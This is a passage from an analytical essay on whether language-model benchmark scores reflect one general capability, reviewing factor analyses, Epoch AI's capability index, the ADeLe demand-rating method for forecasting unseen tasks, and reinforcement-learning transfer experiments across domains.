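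Van der Maas and colleagues compare two ways of understanding a general factor. It could be a common cause, the way temperature causes the readings on several thermometers, or a summary, like an economic index, which combines many figures but does not cause them. Under both mutualism and Thomson's model, *g* is an index. It does predict success at school and work, as its defenders would point out, but an index can do that too. After a century of research, psychologists have not agreed on what *g* would be if it were a cause.

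Data on how abilities change over time can separate some of these accounts. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better at the start gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, unlike the *g* account. A released language model no longer changes, so a similar study of AI would have to use versions saved during training.

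### How closely benchmark scores agree

The earliest studies of language models used methods from intelligence research. Kearns describes two of them. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models with 410 million to 530 billion parameters and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They identified three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The fit was poor by the usual standards, as they had expected with so few models. The comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

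Ilić and Gignac (2024) began with 3,862 open models and cut them to 591, mainly by removing near-duplicates. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. They could not get an acceptable fit when they grouped the tests by the kinds of ability in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but they did with a general factor behind every test and one further factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores. According to Krakauer, they concluded that the results justify talk of "achievement" rather than intelligence. This distinction matters for transfer because a model's achievement can come from practice on the tasks tested.

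More recent collections show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics benchmarks measured a separate mathematical ability, we would expect a larger difference. However, some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common.

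Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, is closer to the analyst's problem because four of its 12 benchmarks represent paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with tools. The scores come from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same way. Across the 96 model configurations with all 12 scores, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average of 0.79. The four economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other, and did not form a separate factor. However, several factors predicted held-out benchmarks somewhat better than one factor did under the best-fitting methods. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Its scores also came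 from Artificial Analysis, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

Factor analysis does not find a general factor in every set of scores. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variation, but a good fit required three. Models that did well on two of the refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on one that rewards answering harmless requests. These benchmarks measure propensities more than capabilities, so the result does not weaken the evidence that capability benchmarks agree. It does show that such agreement is a property of the scores rather than of the method, and so needs explaining.

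Even with perfect agreement, the analyst would learn only how the models rank. If the models ranked in the same order on pricing errors as on contest problems, but each caught only 5 to 15 percent of the errors, the correlation could be 1 and the best model would still miss at least 85 percent.

### The effects of size and release date

Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very unequal ability. Imagine ten old models that average 20 percent on each of two benchmarks and ten new ones that average 80 percent on each. Within each group, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points, and scores on one are unrelated to scores on the other. The correlation across all 20 models is still 0.97, because the new models are far better at both. But knowing which of two new models scores higher on one benchmark would not help predict which scores higher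 on the other.

Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

Researchers can reduce the effect by predicting each score from a model's size or release date, then analyzing only the differences between the predicted and actual scores. The table shows the results of three studies.

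| Models and tests | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,395 open models, 19 tasks | Size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 19 major models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | Share of variation in first component | 90% | 77% |
| 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | Release date | Share of common variation in first factor | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The top row is from Kearns, the middle one from Krakauer and the bottom one from Zhu. The percentages in the last two rows are not comparable, because Krakauer's are shares of all the variation in scores and Zhu's are shares of only the variation that benchmarks have in common. But in all three studies, the adjustment removed a substantial part of the agreement and left most of it.

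Kearns used tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. Before the adjustment for model size, correlations ran from 0.11, between a task about sports and a puzzle about who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up the properties of listed objects. A factor analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor that accounted for 72 percent of the common variation. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities and each capability affects scores along an S-shaped curve. The three largest factors in that model accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory and mostly reflected model size.

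Another result in the same thesis casts doubt on this conclusion. When Kearns kept the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three largest factors had 41, 37 and 14 percent, almost the same as before. So the curve, not the allowance for size, apparently broke up the dominant factor. Kearns's model predicted scores on held-out tasks with a lower average error than an existing method, 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64).

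If making a model larger gives it more general ability, then adjusting scores for size also removes some of the effect of that ability. Zhu similarly argues that later models have better data and training methods, so the part of their scores that tracks release date includes real progress. A fall in the correlation after adjustment therefore doesn't show how much of the general factor was spurious. The adjusted correlation is still useful to someone choosing among current models, which are usually similar in size or age, because it shows how well one benchmark predicts another among such models.

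### Signs of a second dimension

Epoch AI treats the agreement between benchmarks as good enough to summarize each language model's results in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method also gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which define an S-shaped curve along which a model's expected result rises with its index. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index can compare models that never took the same tests, as long as results from other models link those tests. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score.

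The index reproduces the actual scores well, which is evidence for a single general ability. The fact that it produces one number is not evidence, because the index assumes a single dimension. There are separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model that scores 155 on the general index and 160 on the mathematics index is as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, but worse at other things. When developers train a model for particular benchmarks, the index overstates what the model can do.

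Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation, and its largest weights were all positive and of similar size, as one would expect if it measured general capability.

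The second component was only borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer, does office work or plays the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to vision tests and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named the dimension "Claudiness" and notes that it matches Anthropic's known priorities. Epoch AI filled in the table's many missing scores using the results of similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than they are.

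Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers specialize. The analysis uses four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80 percent among seven models from the following months. It accounted for 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on, when models trained to reason at length began to appear.

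That last figure rests on four models. Krakauer calls it descriptive and says that the data cannot confirm a second factor, but a check in the paper's appendix suggests that the figure is even weaker evidence than this implies. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the previous period's seven models 10,000 times to remove any real relation between benchmarks. In one shuffle out of 20, the first component still accounted for 64 percent or more of the variance. With only four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The 64 percent is therefore almost no evidence of whether the general factor fell, or even of whether these four models had one.

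Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. If the remaining scores on the five benchmarks have equal variances, their average correlation is −0.25 by arithmetic alone. The pairs that stayed positive may still be informative. They include competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding.

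Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used much more data, with answers to individual questions from over 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, from a single general factor to a separate factor for each benchmark. They settled on a combination, in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor rose strongly and consistently with model size. Some of the specific factors hardly changed with size but varied with how developers had trained the models. For instance, models trained to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor for an instruction-following benchmark and lower on the factor for MuSR, a reasoning benchmark.

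Hardy and colleagues report associations and do not claim that the training caused the losses. They also note that many of the 4,000 entries are modified copies of a few base models, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would. The same applies to Kearns's sample, which comes from the same leaderboard. Under every structure Hardy and colleagues tried, some questions remained linked in ways unrelated to the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

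The choice of structure matters most at the top of the ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the average score, about 90 percent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1 percent did. Buyers tend to choose from the very top, where a high average score is least reliable as a sign of general ability.

### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

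Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much as they do now. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. They do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things, so scores on different benchmarks go up together.

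The one-factor equations fit the contingent world as well as they fit the deep one. Suppose that each developer divides its budget equally among mathematics, coding and office work, and that each score depends on the amount spent on that area plus some luck. Suppose also that practice in mathematics doesn't improve coding. The three scores would still correlate, because developers with larger budgets would tend to score higher in all three areas. In the equations, *g* would then be the size of a developer's budget. It would predict scores, but it would not be an ability of the models.

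The history of AI includes both narrow abilities and abilities that transfer across tasks. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word in fairly unselected text, and this same training helped them beat systems that researchers had built specially for various language tasks.

The case for the deep explanation is strongest where test scores correlate without an obvious commercial reason. Epoch AI found correlations between categories nearly as high as those within them, and scores on Zhu's economic benchmarks correlated with scores on the academic ones. The link with model size that Hardy and colleagues found is also consistent with this explanation, since making a model larger does not target any particular skill. But larger models usually come from developers who can also afford more and better training data,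 so the effects of size and targeted work are hard to separate in leaderboard data.

However, Epoch AI counts the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and multi-step work, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If everything depended on one ability, a developer's priorities should not affect which tasks its models are relatively good at. But the dimension is small, and a mild form of the deep explanation could allow for it, since one ability might account for most of a model's performance while specialized training improves it on some tasks.

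Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' spending. Developers invest heavily in specialized material, such as practice environments for particular industries, where a model attempts realistic tasks and a program scores the results. This would seem wasteful if general ability were enough. But the spending shows only what developers expect to be useful. They might buy insurance tasks because those improve only insurance work, or because practice on a wide range of tasks improves all of a model's work. Epoch AI notes that the second explanation is possible.

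Epoch AI proposes a better test, using a benchmark that measures something unusual that no model has seen in training. If scores on it closely followed the general dimension, that would favor the deep explanation over the contingent one, because nobody would have spent money to improve them. A weak relationship would favor the contingent explanation. But developers keep much of their training data secret, so outsiders cannot be sure what is unusual for a model. Published benchmarks are also a biased sample, since tests on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention.

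For the insurer, such a test could consist of newly written pricing sheets with faults in the source of a figure. The tester would give them to many models of similar size and age, including some whose developers have shown no interest in finance. If scores across all these models closely matched the general index, it would be hard to attribute the match to targeted work on insurance. It could still come from targeted work on other skills the test requires, such as reading spreadsheets. A weak match would be harder to interpret, because it could also mean that the test was too short or that nearly every model failed it.

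The two explanations also differ on what should happen when a developer changes one thing. If the deep explanation is right, training that makes a model truly better at contest mathematics should also help it with pricing sheets. If the contingent one is right, that training should help little, and a model that lags on pricing sheets should catch up once it has had as much practice with them as other models. Some experiments therefore give models equal preparation before comparing them. Leaderboards cannot provide this evidence because the models they list differ in size, data, training and budget all at once.

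Many possibilities lie between these two worlds. In Thomson's model, tasks overlap to varying degrees, so training on one helps others in proportion to the skills they share. If tasks are related this way, the analyst could expect an AI that does well in contests to multiply correctly on a pricing sheet, which uses some of the same skills, but would have no particular reason to expect it to ask which years the claims came from.

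Epoch AI doubts that progress would stop in the contingent world. Developers with enough data and computing power could go on adding skills, but they would have to invest in each one separately. An insurer buying a model would therefore need to know whether developers have invested in the particular ability it wants to use. In the deep world, where one ability lies behind everything, the insurer could pick the model with the highest general score.

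## Predicting performance on untested tasks

If one ability underlies a model's scores on many tasks, an estimate of that ability should predict scores that were left out of the estimate. Testing such predictions is the most direct way to find out whether a capability estimate does more than summarize past results. Researchers set aside the scores on some tasks, called held-out tasks, build the estimate from the rest, and compare its predictions with the actual scores.

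How much the test proves depends on which tasks the researchers set aside. It is fairly easy to forecast how a model will do on one more pricing sheet after it has worked through a thousand of them, but much harder for the insurer's analyst, who has only contest scores.

### Rating the demands of a question

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, begin with the questions instead of the scores. An average score, they argue, is a poor basis for forecasts. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8 percent on AIME problems, but that figure does not tell anyone which problems it will solve, and it is even less informative about other benchmarks. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has four steps:

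1. Rate each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. Five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.
2. Give the model a large set of rated questions and grade its answers.
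3. For each scale, find the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. This level is its ability on that scale.
4. Forecast the model's success on a new question by comparing its abilities with the question's demands.

As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 should be able to answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 a question at level 5. Zhou and colleagues leave checking these proportions to future work, and one of their examples suggests the levels are rough. In the Sally–Anne task, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. They say this question may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean one person in 1,000 can answer it, but most children can by about age five.

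GPT-4o rated every question, using written descriptions and examples of each level. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 questions, 50 for each scale, and settled on one level when their ratings differed. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. The full battery has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and 15 models answered them. The strongest was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024.

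In the third step, Zhou and colleagues account for questions that are hard in several ways at once. To measure success at level 3 of natural-science knowledge, they use only questions where no other demand is above 3. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62 percent of 3,785 questions correctly, and its ability on this scale, based on the same questions, is 4.3. Adding many more copies of the hardest questions would lower its average below 40 percent but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

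The scales also help with the dispute over whether language models can reason. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5 percent on the school problems of GSM8K and 13.3 percent on the hard section of OlymMATH, an olympiad benchmark, although both are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative and logical reasoning were 4.5 and 4.3. A typical GSM8K problem demands levels 2 and 1 on those scales, while a typical hard OlymMATH problem demands about 4 on several scales and sometimes 5. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says that AI can reason "but only to a point". The ratings explain why the second score is lower, but they don't by themselves explain why it is as low as 13 percent, since demands of 4 are slightly below the model's abilities. A forecaster also needs a rule for combining the scales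 to explain that.

### A pricing question worked through

Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a simple rule of this kind in their supplement. It uses σ, the S-shaped function from psychological testing, to turn each difference between ability and demand into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 when the two are equal. The rule then averages the 18 results together with the chance of guessing correctly.

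Suppose a question shows the insurer's pricing sheet, with a note that customers used to pay a larger share of each loss, and asks which of four figures makes the price wrong. The ratings and abilities below are invented.

| Scale | Demand | Ability | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant information | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
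| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Each of the other 15 scales | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.95 |

With four options, the chance of guessing correctly is 0.25, which makes 19 numbers in all. The version of the rule that best separated successes from failures takes the fourth root of each number, averages the roots and raises the average to the fourth power. This gives low numbers somewhat more weight than an ordinary average would. Here the roots add up to 18.16, their average is 0.956, and the forecast is 0.956⁴, or about 83 percent.

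That forecast seems far too high. To answer the question, the model must notice that the note matters, and on that scale alone its chance is 27 percent. The 16 easy scales outweigh the hard one, so even if the model's ability to identify relevant information were zero, the forecast would fall only to 77 percent. The rule also gives odd results for questions that nobody could answer by guessing. Their zero for guessing enters the average, so the forecast can never exceed 81 percent, however able the model.

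Zhou and colleagues present the rule as one easily understood option among many, but their main results use a random forest, a trained predictor that combines many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the ratings, such as whether the demand for identifying relevant information is above 3, and ends in a forecast. They train a separate forest for each model on that model's graded answers. The forest isn't given the ability profile, but it can learn that a high demand on one scale is enough to make the model fail.

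### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues judge the forecasts in two ways. The ranking score, which researchers call the AUROC, is the chance that a question the model answered correctly had a higher forecast than one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. For the calibration error, they sort the forecasts into ten groups and measure the average gap between the forecast and actual success rates. An error of 0.01 is one percentage point.

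A forecaster needs to be well calibrated and to distinguish the questions a model will answer correctly from those it won't. If a model answers 84 percent of questions correctly, forecasting an 84 percent chance of success on every question gives perfect calibration but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compared the forest with two predictors that work from the text of a question. One is a small Llama model that they fine-tuned to predict success, and the other is a forest that uses an average of numerical codes for the words in the question. The table gives the ranking score and then the calibration error. The figures come from the study's preprint and are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

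| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.805 / 0.032 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.740 / 0.047 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.692 / 0.121 | 0.480 / 0.114 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings rank questions no better than the trained Llama does, but they have an advantage when the benchmark is new. The predictor that uses word codes then does slightly worse than a coin flip, probably because it had learned which vocabulary goes with easy benchmarks, and the new benchmark used different words. A rating such as "needs level 4 logical reasoning" means the same thing in any benchmark.

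The result for whole benchmarks is good evidence that a model's past answers help predict its performance on other kinds of question. With a ranking score of 0.747, the forecast still puts about one pair in four in the wrong order, but people may do worse without help. Zhou and colleagues cite a test by Nicholas Carlini in which people's forecasts of GPT-4's performance were only marginally better than chance.

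It is less clear how far the forecasts support the idea of 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues tried a forest with only three ratings: how unusual the question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess. None of these is an ability, yet the forest's ranking score was 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. With the six most useful ratings, the score on new benchmarks was 0.742, almost the same as with all of them. The forecasts therefore depend partly on features of the questions that have little to do with reasoning or knowledge, and only a few scales are needed for the rest of their success.

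GPT-4o rated the questions and was also the most predictable of the 15 models, possibly because it rated the questions it found hard as more demanding. This is probably not the main reason, since ratings by DeepSeek-V3 gave similarly good forecasts. Zhou and colleagues also removed about 12 percent of the questions because two automated graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right, which may have made GPT-4o look more predictable than it is.

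### Objections to factor analysis

Zhou and colleagues designed their scales partly as an alternative to factor analysis. They object that its results depend on which models a researcher includes. They think different samples of models are the most likely reason that Burnell and colleagues found different factors from Ilić and Gignac only months apart. They also point out that researchers have to name the factors afterwards by looking at which benchmarks are grouped together, and that factors can't be used to predict performance on a question or benchmark outside the analysis.

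Their strongest example is models that reason at length. Before these appeared, the reasoning scales might not have distinguished models very well, and a factor analysis might have merged reasoning with something else. Once developers began training models to reason, differences on those scales became informative. A researcher who had kept only the dimensions that distinguished older models would have missed the change.

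So they add a scale whenever they can conceive of many tasks that need a high level of one ability but not of another, whether or not the two are correlated in current models. This guards against losing a distinction too early. A conceivable difference between tasks lets researchers look for two separate abilities in models, but it doesn't show that models have them.

The estimates have an advantage over factor scores because one model's abilities stay the same when another model joins the study. But they still depend somewhat on the choice of questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that using only questions where no other demand is higher makes the estimates depend on which demands tend to occur together in the battery. If most questions that need difficult logic also need difficult mathematics, a weakness in mathematics will lower the estimate for logic.

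The ratings also show that many benchmarks are poor measures of what they are supposed to test. Zhou and colleagues required a benchmark's questions to range widely in how much they demand of the ability being tested and to demand little of any other, and none of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for instance, is presented as a test of medical calculation, but its questions vary most usefully in how much text the model has to search. Its score is therefore a poor basis for predicting how well a model will do medical arithmetic.

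### Zhu's two tests

Zhu forecasts a new model's score on a benchmark that other models have already attempted, whereas Zhou and colleagues forecast how a model they have already tested will answer a new benchmark.

The leaderboard had 548 model configurations, each a model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort. Zhu kept the 421 with enough scores on the 12 benchmarks, including the four economic ones. Both of Zhu's main tests use the 96 configurations with all 12 scores.

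In one test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own by comparing the real scores with tables of random numbers of the same size. In the real scores, the first factor accounts for as much variation as 9.53 benchmarks would on their own, far above the 1.79 that random tables rarely exceed. The second accounts for 0.91, below the corresponding limit of 1.57 for random tables. By the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, there is one factor. The result was the same after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, so the economic benchmarks did not have a separate factor.

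Zhu also extracted three factors, contrary to the rule, to see what they would look like. All four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same factor. So did a test of broad knowledge, and its loading of 0.69 was higher than those of two of the economic benchmarks. This factor is therefore hard to interpret as economic ability.

In the other test, Zhu predicted scores on each economic benchmark from the remaining 11 benchmarks, summarized either as a plain average or as three factors. For each summary, Zhu fitted a statistical model to four fifths of the configurations and forecast the scores of the rest. With ridge regression, which fits straight-line relationships and keeps the weights small, the average explained 77 percent of the variation in economic scores and the three factors explained 81 percent. The typical error fell from 0.47 standard deviations with the average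 to 0.43 with the factors. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for the fourth.

A second linear method gave almost the same improvement. But with two methods based on decision trees, the plain average predicted better on all four benchmarks, and by a much larger margin. On squared error, three factors were better than the average by 0.037 with ridge regression and worse by 0.23 with a random forest. The tree methods forecast less accurately even from the average alone, and they got worse when given three inputs and only 96 configurations to learn from, which is a reason to trust the linear result more. However, Zhu's plan did not specify which method would decide the question, so the advantage of several factors is less certain than if it had specified ridge regression.

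The two tests can disagree because a pattern counts as a factor only if it is larger than chance would produce among 96 configurations, whereas it can improve a forecast by reducing the errors slightly but consistently. For example, some models might be a little better at following long procedures than their average score suggests. This strength might affect several benchmarks too weakly to register as a factor, but knowing about it would still help to forecast scores on each of them.

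Using three factors also improved the forecasts for seven of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the predictive result does not show that economic work needs a special ability. Zhu found that one number leaves out some useful information about many kinds of benchmark.

Zhu's test also withheld only part of the relevant data. When the method forecast one economic benchmark, its inputs still included the other three. Zhu says that removing all four together would have been a sharper test, but did not run it. The method also learned from other models' scores on the benchmark it was forecasting. An insurer could therefore use it to estimate how a new model would do on pricing sheets that dozens of other models had already attempted, but not on sheets that no model had attempted.

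### Forecasts for stronger models

Earlier, in 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws to forecast the performance of models that developers had not yet built. According to Zhou and colleagues, the method reduces many models' benchmark scores to a few underlying capabilities. Within a family of models, each capability rises by a fixed amount whenever training computation is multiplied by a fixed factor. A researcher can extend this trend to a larger model in the family and convert the result into a forecast for a harder benchmark. The method needs earlier models' results on that benchmark, and it forecasts an average score, not success on particular questions.

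Zhu's predictive test partly supports the idea for newer models, since a few dimensions again predicted performance on work with tools. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, three factors explained 88 percent of the variation. Individual forecasts could still be far off, as when a version of Grok 4.3 without extended reasoning beat its forecast by 1.14 standard deviations. Zhu does not report a test that used only older models to forecast newer ones, so the result is little evidence about models stronger than those already tested. Outsiders would also struggle to apply the original method to leading models, because developers often keep the models' size and training computation secret.

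Zhou and colleagues plotted abilities against model size in two model families and found that gains shrank between the second-largest and largest models on nearly every ability scale. A straight line fitted to the smaller models would probably have overestimated the largest models' abilities. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers only two families and model size is not the same as training computation.

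An S-shaped curve does not solve the problem, because weak models' scores give little information about its upper part. Suppose that models at levels 0, 1 and 2 of some general capability score about 2, 5 and 12 percent on a benchmark. The curve σ(*x* − 4) fits these scores and forecasts 88 percent for a model at level 6. The curve 0.5 × σ(1.06*x* − 3.29) stays within 0.2 points of the first at all three levels but forecasts only 48 percent at level 6, because it never rises above 50 percent. A ceiling like this could exist because half the questions require something none of the models can do. Errors in the answer key would also create a ceiling, though usually a higher one.

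With ADeLe, a tester can run a new model on the battery instead of extrapolating from weaker models. But the battery has too few hard questions. o1 answered 84 percent of the battery correctly and still succeeded often at level 5, so its abilities on some scales are higher than the questions could measure. To estimate them, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20, and they give this assumption as much weight as all the data points on the curve combined. The estimate for a model that rarely fails therefore depends heavily on this assumption.

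Forecasts for strong models also got worse on new benchmarks. The ranking score for o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710, according to the preprint, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drops to a lack of very hard questions and to gaps in the combinations of demands that the battery covers. Both explanations are plausible. Today's much stronger models would produce even fewer failures to learn from unless researchers add harder questions.

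### A new benchmark and a new kind of work

A benchmark that is new to the predictor may still resemble others in its training data. The 20 benchmarks in the battery come from only nine papers. Three of the benchmarks, MenatQA, TempReason and TimeQA, are all intended to test reasoning about the timing of events, so withholding one could leave two similar ones in the training data. The forecasts for new benchmarks might have been less accurate if Zhou and colleagues had withheld similar benchmarks together.

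All 20 benchmarks also share a format. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with long answers or several acceptable ones, and kept only questions that an automated grader could mark. They did not test models that work with tools over many steps. The evidence covers written questions with a definite answer, although Cambridge Judge Business School writes that the ability profile can predict performance on "any tasks – including unfamiliar ones". Checking a real pricing file could involve opening several documents, asking a colleague where a figure came from and deciding when to stop looking. The forecasts have not been tested on this kind of work, though the scales may describe some of its demands well.

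Results from closely related tasks may be a better guide to performance on an untested task than general scores. Zhu describes a 2026 study in which Wan and colleagues built benchmarks for particular occupations and compared them with general ones as predictors of GDPval scores. The occupational benchmarks did as well or better in most comparisons. The study covered only ten models, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the expectation that a test resembling a job will predict performance on that job.

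The actuarial exams that Chen and colleagues used would be a good test of the demand ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 93 percent on standard knowledge but 56 percent on the case questions. A tester could rate the case questions, train the predictor on the model's answers to everything else, and use it to forecast the case score. A forecast near 56 percent would mean that the ratings had captured what makes the cases hard for the model. If the forecast were near 93 percent, the ratings would have missed it, and the insurer would know this before relying on the model for pricing.

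## How training on one kind of task affects others

Training experiments give better evidence than accurate score forecasts about why models that do well on one kind of task also do well on another. Researchers train a copy of a model on one task family, then compare it with the original on others. The two models differ only in this extra training, so size, budget or release date cannot explain the result.

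Suppose one general ability, *g*, underlies performance on both contest problems and pricing sheets, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8. If practice on contest problems raises a model's *g* by half a standard deviation, its contest score should rise by 0.45 standard deviations and its pricing score by 0.40. In Thomson's model of many small skills, the rise in the pricing score would depend on how much the skills used in the two tasks overlap.

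Neither result would be conclusive. If the pricing score stays the same, the practice may have improved only the part of the contest score that does not depend on *g*, such as knowledge of contest tricks. If the pricing score rises, the practice may only have led the model to use something it had already learned. Similarly, a student who loses marks in mathematics for not writing answers in the box will, once corrected, also do better on a physics exam that uses boxes, without having learned any mathematics or physics.

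### Learning from checkable answers

Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The most common version, GRPO, calculates an "advantage" for each attempt by subtracting the average reward for all the attempts at that problem, then dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards.

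For example, suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to write what it wrote in the correct attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the wrong ones.

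If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the method can build only on answers the model already produces at least occasionally. This is one reason to suspect that it brings out existing abilities instead of creating new ones, although many small improvements could add up to something the original model could almost never do.

### Practice in one domain, tests in another

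Researchers usually group task families into domains, such as mathematics or code. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used six: mathematics, code, science, logic, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it). They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose clearly after training in other domains, while scores in logic, simulation and tables rose mainly after training in the same domain.

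Four other studies ran similar experiments. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared mathematics and code with "knowledge-intensive" questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, code and puzzles. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced programs that generate unlimited problems of more than 100 kinds. The table gives one result from each study, in percentage points.

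| Study | Parameters | Practice | Change in that domain | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 40,000 mathematics problems | +3.1 | −1.8 on average |
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion | 20,000 mathematics problems | +25.0 | Puzzles +13.4, code −3.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 billion | 5,000 mathematics problems | +25.7 | Science +9.0, logic +9.0, puzzles +3.8 |
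| Stojanovski and colleagues | 3 billion | Generated problems about algorithms | +7.4 on a new task | Algebra +29.1, geometry +22.3 |

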